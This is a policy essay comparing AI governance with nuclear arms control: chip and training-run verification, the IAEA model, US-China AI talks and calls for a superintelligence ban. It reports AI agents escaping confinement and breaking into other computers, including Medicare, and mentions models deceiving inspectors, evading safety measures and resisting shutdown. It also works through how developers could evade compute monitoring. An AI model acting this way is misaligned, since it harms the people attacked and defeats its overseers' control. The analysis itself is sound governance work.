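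The convention's consensus rule lets any one country block a decision. A majority vote on these weapons might have gone very differently, since 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on them in October, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). But the consensus rule alone does not prevent a ban. The ban on blinding lasers passed under the same rule in 1995 because no country cared enough about those lasers to use its veto.

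Autonomous weapons meet none of the four conditions. Armies want them, dozens of countries can build drones, and a country that gave them up could lose battles to one that didn't. They are also hard to distinguish from human-controlled weapons, because a person may approve a strike so quickly that the machine has in effect made the decision. Because autonomous weapons are such a hard case, failure in Geneva doesn't rule out easier agreements, but it does show that 13 years of early warning and wide public support aren't enough when the strongest military powers object.

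Waiting could also make autonomous weapons harder to restrict. ABC News reports activists' claims that armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, though no one has deployed such drones widely. If armies come to depend on them, negotiators will be trying to restrict a weapon that armies already rely on, as they were with landmines in 1995.

### Objections to acting early and to waiting

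People who make rules early may pick the wrong danger. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, points out that the laser ban outlaws a laser designed to blind a soldier but not one that burns him to death. The post questions whether governments should ban a specific technology based on the science and emotions of one period. This worry is stronger for AI because the technology changes so fast. Rules written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots and missed agents that break into other companies' computers.

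The best reply is that rules can change. American officials loosened the recombinant DNA guidelines within a few years, once experience suggested the risks were smaller than feared. But guidelines are much easier to revise than treaties, so this is an argument for putting the technical details outside the treaty.

Early rules may also favour the companies and countries already ahead. A large developer can afford lawyers, safety tests and government inspections, while a new one may not. Governments could see an agreement between the United States and China as an attempt to stop everyone else from catching up, much as India saw the NPT. Exempting small developers would help new companies, but not the countries that are behind. Waiting doesn't avoid this problem, because the powerful are even less likely to consult anyone in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues note that after the financial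 crisis, rich countries did much of the rule-making and poorer ones had little say.

Crises also produce bad laws. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States enacted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. The government later used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had not authorised this. After an AI disaster, a frightened government might demand access to everyone's chatbot conversations.

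People who expect rules only after a crisis can answer that emergency powers don't have to be permanent or unchecked. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance what would trigger these powers and courts to be able to limit them. That would help, but some Patriot Act powers had expiry dates, and Congress kept extending them for years.

The most serious objection to waiting for a crisis is that rules made afterwards may come too late. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it, and some disasters might leave no government able to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that they are making a forecast and don't want anyone to wait on purpose. A small shock may also be enough to bring agreement, as Starfish Prime helped to show. But no one can choose the size of the first disaster, so even people who accept the forecast have reason to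 keep trying for early rules.

### Drafting now for adoption later

As a middle course between Cooper's hope and its own pessimism, the Chatham House paper recommends that governments write rules now and adopt them when a crisis, or a change of leaders, makes agreement possible. Wilkinson and colleagues call these "off-the-shelf" agreements. Negotiators would settle the purpose and main duties in advance but write the rest in separate parts, so that governments could use whichever parts fit the emergency. They would also agree on "red lines", such as AI's use in designing biological weapons, that would trigger particular responses if crossed.

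The paper's example is a 2016 agreement to phase down HFCs, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States led work on a full draft years before enough governments were ready to sign. Although the paper is about crises, no sudden disaster brought about this agreement. It is better evidence that governments can draft an agreement early and adopt it when politics change, whatever the cause.

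A treaty would be of little use without people ready to carry it out. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency powers as well as a research role, and to form joint teams that could investigate incidents across borders. They recommend private channels between rival governments, like the Cold War hotline, and ways to shut models down quickly. They also want allied countries to prepare to investigate together and jointly announce who or what caused a disaster. That last proposal matters most when, unlike at Hiroshima, the cause is unclear and governments would otherwise spend months disputing whether AI was to blame.

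Most of this is worth doing even if no crisis comes, and very little of it requires the United States and China to agree first. The treaty text is the difficult part. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that negotiators could make progress on a draft by leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. But disagreements over enforcement and sovereignty were much of the reason the Baruch Plan failed, and a draft without provisions on them would leave governments to argue about the hardest questions during an emergency.

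Russia's refusal in Geneva even to "negotiate" suggests that some powers will resist drafting too, because they know a finished text creates pressure to sign. A smaller group of willing countries could write one sooner without them. But the United States backed the HFC draft from the start, and when the crisis came, Washington and Beijing might both still reject an AI draft that neither had helped to write.

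## Where AI resembles nuclear technology and where it differs

Cooper chose nuclear technology as a model for AI rules, as many scholars have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers mostly agree that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and hostile uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on an enormous scale. They disagree about how far rules designed for uranium can work for software.

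Two equally dangerous technologies can still need different rules, because governments control a technology through whatever they can find, count or withhold. AI and nuclear technology therefore have to be compared property by property.

### Civil and military use

Uranium is used in both power stations and bombs, but an inspector can measure how close it is to weapons grade. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need. A typical reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5% and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90% or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more.

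AI has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment percentage, because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. It also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, so strict limits would sacrifice more benefits. A country can give up enriching uranium and still buy reactor fuel abroad or burn gas, but giving up capable AI would deprive it of something useful in almost every industry.

### The scarce input

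Enrichment is the main barrier to making a uranium bomb because uranium's isotopes are so alike that separating them is difficult and expensive. Governments can therefore limit the weapon by controlling the material.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain with very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that controlled these firms could track every new AI chip from the factory, or stop production.

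AI chips are harder to track than nuclear material once they leave the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but chips give off none. Many chips are also already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

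### How inspectors count uranium

Nuclear inspection starts when a country tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the records against what they find by counting fuel assemblies, measuring material and taking samples. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. If the records and the measured stock disagree, the difference is called "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors look for an explanation.

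The IAEA measures missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. The agency also estimates how long someone would need to turn the material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to check more often when this time is shorter.

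These quantities are partly political. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. But the uranium figures haven't changed since at least 1980.

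The IAEA has to establish that a country's declaration is both correct (the declared material is there) and complete (the country has hidden nothing). Completeness is much harder to establish. The IAEA concentrated on declared sites until 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside them. The agency then sought wider powers, which it obtained in a 1997 model agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes these two tests as the starting point for checking compliance with AI rules.

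The IAEA has never had to police the countries that led the nuclear arms race, and that feature of the nuclear system would be very awkward to copy for AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but in the five recognised nuclear powers it checks only selected facilities, under voluntary offers. An AI agency would have to start with the leading AI countries, the United States and China.

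### Counting chips and training runs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what an AI equivalent of nuclear inspections could look like. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. The location of future chips might be checked by timing their responses to signals from servers around the world, but only if nobody could tamper with the chips.

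Inspectors would then check how the chips had been used, accounting for chip-hours as nuclear inspectors account for kilograms of material. Each data centre would keep a register of its computing jobs, and inspectors would verify it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The operator would have to show that those jobs left too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors could start counting chips by hand at once if governments let them in. Most other checks need years of development. Rerunning jobs, for example, requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets.

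Suppose an agreement required inspection of any training run above 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), and that each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That rate is roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a yardstick. A run at that threshold would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so finishing it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips.

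Those chips would draw about 32 megawatts, and a site that size is easy to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones.

A developer that wanted to cheat could instead run 10,000 chips for 289 days, or link seven sites that each have 5,000 chips and draw only 5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart consider such distributed training a serious problem and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

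The cheat could also wait for better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If that amount halved every year, the same 90-day project would shrink like this:

| Years from now | Operations | Chips | Power | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Large, distinctive cooling plant |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 8 MW | Just below the size satellites reliably find |
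| 5 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 8 | 4 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.13 MW | Little bigger than a shipping container |

The dates depend on the assumed halving rate, but the agency would still have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more places. One proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would already cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster that size is far too small for satellites to find.

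Tracking chips from the factory would still work at these sizes, so Koopmanschap and Barten see hidden stocks of existing chips as the weakest point. Anyone who could gather a million untraced chips and make them work together could complete the example run in about three days. Most of those chips are presumably scattered among many owners, but inspectors can't rule out a large hidden cluster.

### Copies

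Uranium accounting works because material can be in only one place at a time. If a thief takes 25 kg, the store is 25 kg short. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a file that can be copied without changing the original, so no stocktake would reveal the theft. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up a terabyte or two and fits on a portable drive.

Hatz reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through chips, accept that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats the speed of spread as the key difference between the two technologies.

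Much of the copying is legal, because some developers release open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but Epoch AI's estimate of four months is similar, and so was AISI's for cyber tasks. A model that matches another on a benchmark may still do worse at real work, so the practical gap could be longer. It would still be much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed to match the American atomic bomb.

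Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it, so controlling chips could stop a gang from running a million copies of a large model, but probably not from running a single copy.

Free copies of AI models also make it harder to apply the bargain behind the NPT, in which countries accept inspection in return for access to civil technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses this bargain as a possible template for AI. But a government has little reason to admit inspectors in exchange for a model it can download a few months later. Access to chips would be a better incentive, since chips can't be downloaded.

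### Ownership and visible use

Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private companies build frontier AI and know more about it than their regulators do. Private ownership still gives regulators some advantages, because companies need licences, insurance and customers, and their employees can resign and speak out.

The contrast may be fading in the United States. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He adds that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names no sources for this, but if he is right, the government already has an unacknowledged licensing system of sorts.

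The use of AI is also much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which instruments can pick up from the other side of the world. The same chips in the same building can answer homework questions or attack a bank. OpenAI took almost two months to record that its own agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, so a foreign inspector would have little chance of noticing a similar break-in. Scher and Thiergart suggest making some uses physically difficult. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send answers to users but too little to train a large model.

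### Deterrence

Nuclear weapons deter because each side knows the other could destroy it in return. Hatz cites an argument that the superpowers agreed to the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other.

AI offers no such clear threat. A government cannot show what its best model would do in a war without revealing how to defend against it, and software that works today may fail once the target installs an update. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz describes, would instead base deterrence on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers could sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, so none would dare to race alone for superintelligence.

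Nuclear deterrence discourages countries from using a weapon they already have, whereas the AI version discourages them from building one. Each government would need to know how far its rival's AI projects had progressed, which gets harder as projects get smaller. It would also have to judge when to attack, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. The Cuban missile crisis came close to disaster, which gives little reason to hope that such a balance would arise safely.

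### Acting by itself

Unlike a nuclear warhead, an AI system can try to escape its confinement, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 before breaking into another company. Nuclear inspectors look for people who divert material, but AI inspectors might also have to check whether the system itself was misleading them.

The nearest nuclear precedent here is the licensing of power stations rather than arms control. Hatz describes proposals for "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation under which a developer must show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. This would suit AI if anyone could measure those risks reliably, but engineers understand how a reactor overheats far better than why a model fails to follow instructions.

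An AI system that can act could also help enforce the rules. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

### Secrecy in the 1940s and in 2026

Before the United States had a bomb project, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, and American journals eventually stopped printing it. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

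American officials faced a similar choice in 2026. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did.

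Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods, but the statement doesn't mention a pause. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected.

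The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure but objected to slowing research. She argued that cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies' own account supports her, because if two of them found weaknesses independently, a third could too.

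The government's best reply is that even a short delay is valuable if defenders can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely take longer. A stolen method could reach attackers before then. This is a good argument for guarding the details but a weaker one for stopping the research, because a pause in America also delays the discovery of flaws that others may be about to find.

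Officials in 2026 could have a weak code replaced with a stronger one, whereas those in the 1940s had no way to update a city to withstand an atomic bomb. Secrecy about AI is therefore most useful when it gives people time to fix a weakness. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that developers shouldn't put off safety work until the last moment and rely on secrecy to preserve their lead, because even Los Alamos failed to keep out Soviet spies.

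### An IAEA for AI, or something else

Supporters of an IAEA for AI would have inspectors count chips, which are physical objects like uranium. That is a good answer to the objection that software is intangible. Supporters can also point out that the IAEA began small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, yet 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to the agency. An AI agency could likewise begin with a few huge data centres.

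Another common criticism is that governments disagree about the risks of AI, whereas Hiroshima left no doubt about the danger of the bomb. But agreement about that danger did not lead governments to accept the Baruch Plan in 1946.

The best argument for the nuclear model is that its designers expected cheating. A government that believes secret AI work could give it a decisive military lead has a reason to lie, whereas aviation regulators can usually assume that airlines want to fly safely. Only a system with inspectors, measurements and a right to ask awkward questions has much chance of catching a government that lies.

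Critics reply that the IAEA works because it can count something that corresponds closely to the danger. AI capabilities have no equivalent, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), so an AI version of the agency would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. Inspectors could count chips instead, but the same chips can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, and a dangerous model can be moved elsewhere as a file.

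Aviation is in some ways a better comparison for AI than nuclear technology. Private companies build the product, almost everyone wants to use it, and safety improves as investigators study accidents and share what they learn. Countries agree on minimum standards through a UN agency, national regulators apply them, and a government can refuse entry to airlines from countries that don't meet them. A similar body for AI could set standards for testing and incident reports, and members could close their markets to models from countries that ignored those standards.

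The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts pressure on governments without a treaty or inspections. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. A similar list could work for AI if cloud companies and chip makers responded as banks do. But neither this approach nor the one used in aviation would help much against a great power building a secret military system, and the United States and China are too important to most countries for a blacklist to hurt them much.

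Biosecurity is the closest match to AI's copying problem. A dangerous virus can multiply from a tiny sample, ordinary laboratories have the equipment to work with it, and much of the necessary knowledge is public. But biosecurity rules are among the weakest. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had no inspectors to catch the secret Soviet programme, and it still has none. Practical measures are more useful, such as having companies that make DNA to order check what customers are buying. Cloud companies could check large customers in a similar way.

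Supporters of these regulatory models often have different dangers in mind. An inspectorate makes sense for the largest training runs, aviation-style standards for products that companies sell openly, and biosecurity measures for AI models that anyone can copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that also found no single regulatory model that fits.

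### Which lessons carry over

The nuclear practices that carry over best to AI are counting a scarce input and checking, as the IAEA does, that declarations are complete as well as correct. Governments could apply both to the biggest data centres now. The gradual growth of the IAEA's powers is also a sensible precedent, and the failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against asking a rival to accept permanent inferiority.

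The IAEA's exemption for the leading powers and its reliance on fixed quantities do not carry over to AI. Most importantly, nuclear accounting does not cover dangerous things that people can copy for free.

This is a problem for Cooper, who worried mainly about misuse. Criminals and extremists can use models that others have already trained, so inspecting large training runs would at most delay when they get a given capability. Inspections would do more to reduce the risk that a developer builds something it can't control. Her premise that AI needs rules comparable to those for nuclear technology is therefore more convincing for loss of control than for most of the threats she named.

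The nuclear comparison supports a better argument for urgency than the one Cooper used. Nuclear diplomats could take decades because inspectors would still be able to find and weigh uranium afterwards. But if the computing needed for a given AI capability halves every year, satellites that could detect the training of a model today would miss the training of an equally capable one in two years.

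## The international rules Cooper asked for

Cooper wanted the United States, China and other leading AI countries to build a consensus on safety principles and standards. *Apel o globalne reguły w sprawie AI* (2026), a Nasz Dziennik report based on agency copy, puts the phrase about principles and standards in quotation marks, in Polish. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East uses "safety principles and standards" in a paraphrase.

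In the quoted passages, Cooper doesn't say whether the consensus would be legally binding, or whether it would cover military systems and open-weight models. Nor does she say who would test the models, who would check that countries complied, what would happen to those that didn't, or which organisation would oversee the system. A minister who hopes to start a negotiation has good reason not to announce the outcome first. But "international rules" can mean anything from a non-binding statement of principles to a ban, and someone could sensibly support one and oppose the other.

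### From shared principles to a ban

Suppose an American company has trained a model that can take over a small firm's computer network by itself, roughly what Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests. The company plans to sell it worldwide. The table lists seven kinds of rule, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of rule | What the company would have to do | What its government would have to do |
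|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Publish a safety policy | Sign a declaration and encourage companies to follow it |
| Technical standards | Measure the model's hacking ability by an agreed method | Help write the method and accept results from other countries |
| Notification of incidents | Report a break-in by the model, or the theft of the model | Warn other governments |
| Required testing | Give outside testers the model and delay its release if it fails | Appoint the testers and block unsafe releases |
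| Treaty with verification | Keep records of training and admit inspectors | Declare its data centres and let foreigners check them |
| Limits on pace | Postpone a larger successor | Hold every company to the limit and agree with rivals when to raise it |
| Ban | Never build a successor above a set level of ability | Outlaw such systems and shut down any project to build one |

The order is rough because a rule's effect depends on both what it demands and how binding it is. A legal duty to report incidents could affect a company more than a voluntary promise to slow down.

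A principle sets an aim, and a standard specifies how to tell whether a company has met it. "Models should not help criminals attack hospitals" is a principle that every government could easily sign. A standard would have to specify which attacks to test, how many attempts the model gets and how much computing it may use. AISI's tests showed that models do better with more computing, so a company could make the same model look much safer by choosing a lower limit. Standards would be harder to agree on than principles, but they would let outsiders check whether companies had met them.

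A requirement to report incidents is the least demanding rule that might have changed what happened in 2026. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours. These include theft of a model, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, deception that gets around safety measures and a significant loss of control. Under such a rule, Australia should have heard about the Medicare breach almost four weeks earlier than it did. But a reporting deadline only helps once the company has noticed the incident, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach.

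How demanding required testing is depends on who has to prove what. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes that developers show their own country's authorities that a system won't cross agreed "red lines", such as copying itself or deceiving its creators. Countries could then refuse market access to companies that don't comply. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't require a global inspectorate, but it depends on a reliable way to show that a model won't deceive anyone, which nobody has yet.

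Some proposals combine several kinds of rule. The Institute for Law & AI describes a "Chips for Peace" framework, in which countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing so that outsiders couldn't undercut them. The offer of benefits resembles the bargain in the NPT. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* discusses a lighter option, a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk" with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and a collective response to emergencies.

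Cooper's "principles and standards" correspond to the first two rows of the table. Her word "guardrails" could also cover required testing, and a draft speech, according to an unconfirmed report, went further. But she asked for much less than the nuclear agreements she held up as a model, which include a treaty with inspectors.

Cooper may have seen principles as a first step. That would be reasonable, since the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit began that way and, according to GCSP's commentary, states almost never start by negotiating a comprehensive regime. But principles alone would do little about the people she named. Criminals using downloaded models would not be party to them, and a government that already sponsors cyberattacks could endorse a principle against such attacks and still continue them.

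### Is it true that no such agreements exist?

Her argument depends partly on the premise that there are "no such agreements between global powers on AI". Many international texts on AI exist, some of them older than her essay, but her premise holds unless one of them commits both the United States and China to safety rules for frontier AI.

The only treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day. It requires governments to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but gives each country some choice in how it deals with private companies. A country is bound only once it ratifies. China took no part in writing the convention.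 The convention exempts national security and leaves out national defence, so it might not cover a state agency that used AI for hacking.

The UN General Assembly has wider membership but cannot make binding rules on AI. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and that July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI skills. Both passed without a vote, and the United States and China each supported the other's text. So they had agreed on some safety principles more than two years before Cooper wrote, but those principles are very general, and both resolutions exclude military uses.

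Another resolution set up the UN scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day Cooper's essay came out. All 193 UN members could meet companies, academics and campaigners there, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

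The dialogue can discuss rules but can't make them. Its mandate so far covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The United States took part at working level, and its representative talked mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

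The preparations for Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put "capacity-building" (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, so Cooper may struggle to interest them with safety principles alone.

The G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China, already has AI guardrails named after Hiroshima. Its members began the "Hiroshima AI Process" at a summit in the city in 2023, and the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Officials updated its reporting system in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the texts G7 leaders adopted in June didn't mention the process.

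The EU's AI Act is much stricter than any of these. It applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and it puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The company in the example would have to do most of what the second and third rows of the table describe, and some of the fourth, though it would not need an official's approval before release.

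The Act is still a law that 27 countries made for their own market, and it doesn't cover military systems. An American company can avoid it by not selling in Europe. In 2026 the EU also postponed by 16 months the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire.

The United States chose a voluntary scheme instead. An order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 allows developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't specify what officials should use the 30 days for, beyond deciding whether a model falls under it. The company in the example could refuse access and release its model anyway.

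### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

When Cooper made her request, there was little public evidence of the agreement closest to it. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported on 15 May that the US and China had agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing to establish shared guardrails for advanced models. The official Chinese version was weaker, with a foreign ministry spokesman saying only that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American think tank CSIS noted in its analysis, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, that Washington had made no matching announcement by then.

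By July, then, the two powers had at most agreed to negotiate guardrails. Cooper's premise was accurate when she published it, if "such agreements" means agreements comparable to the nuclear ones. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons doesn't change this, because it doesn't cover how companies build AI.

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026) called the November meeting the "next round", presumably because American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI. The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to a statement by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which the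 Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that the talks are confined to machines cleverer than any human.

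On 19 November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first refers to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose a minor target by itself. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

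The incident channel is more promising because it fits the third row of the table and could be useful soon. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the American government. But the public statements don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* of the talks warns that leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. By that standard, the two countries had a channel in December but not yet much of a process.

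In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is very close to what Cooper asked for. China is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Meanwhile, the United States has gathered 34 other countries behind a joint statement that favours growth. A country could join both groups, but neither is the single consensus Cooper had in mind.

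Her premise is therefore still true in December, though less clearly than in July. The broadest texts either don't mention military AI or exclude it, while the clearest promises between the United States and China are about military AI. No agreement requires both countries to make their companies test frontier models before release.

### People who asked for more

Cooper's request was mild by the standards of 2026. A few weeks earlier, Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, had written *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wanted Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

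Browne, who spent years working on nuclear disarmament, used the nuclear comparison differently from Cooper. He wrote that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent" because it can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He expects a superintelligent system to be able to do all three. He worries about loss of control rather than misuse, which is why he asks for so much more. He also thinks AISI is an inadequate defence, because it does research and tests companies' models only with their consent.

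Browne argues that every government should be able to accept a ban because no state gains from a technology that no one can control. This follows only if governments believe that no one can control it. A government that expects its own engineers to control superintelligence may see it as the greatest prize and want to build it first. Browne's argument would be much stronger if scientists in rival countries reached the same conclusion about control and their governments listened to them.

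A ban also needs a threshold. Browne describes superintelligence as vastly more capable than humans in every domain. The idea is clear enough, but a regulator would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it, and a company could truthfully say that each new model was not yet superintelligent. Any workable ban would probably have to stop development well short of the danger, by limiting computing or particular abilities, and would prohibit some systems that would have been harmless. The statement Browne signed in 2025 with more than 800 other prominent people allows the prohibition to end once there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

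A British ban would have some effect even before other countries joined, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the banned work abroad, so Britain would lose something by acting first and would reduce the danger very little unless the coalition followed.

ControlAI, the campaign group behind much of the lobbying in Parliament, has asked for binding British regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is easier to support. More than 100 MPs and peers had backed the request by December 2025. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the group was also active in Germany, Canada and the United States. Berger, the interviewee who wanted superintelligence recognised as a security threat, also wanted "serious and significant investment" in British AI. Many of these politicians seem to want British companies to build more AI and governments to forbid one kind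 of it, which is consistent as long as that kind can be kept separate from the rest.

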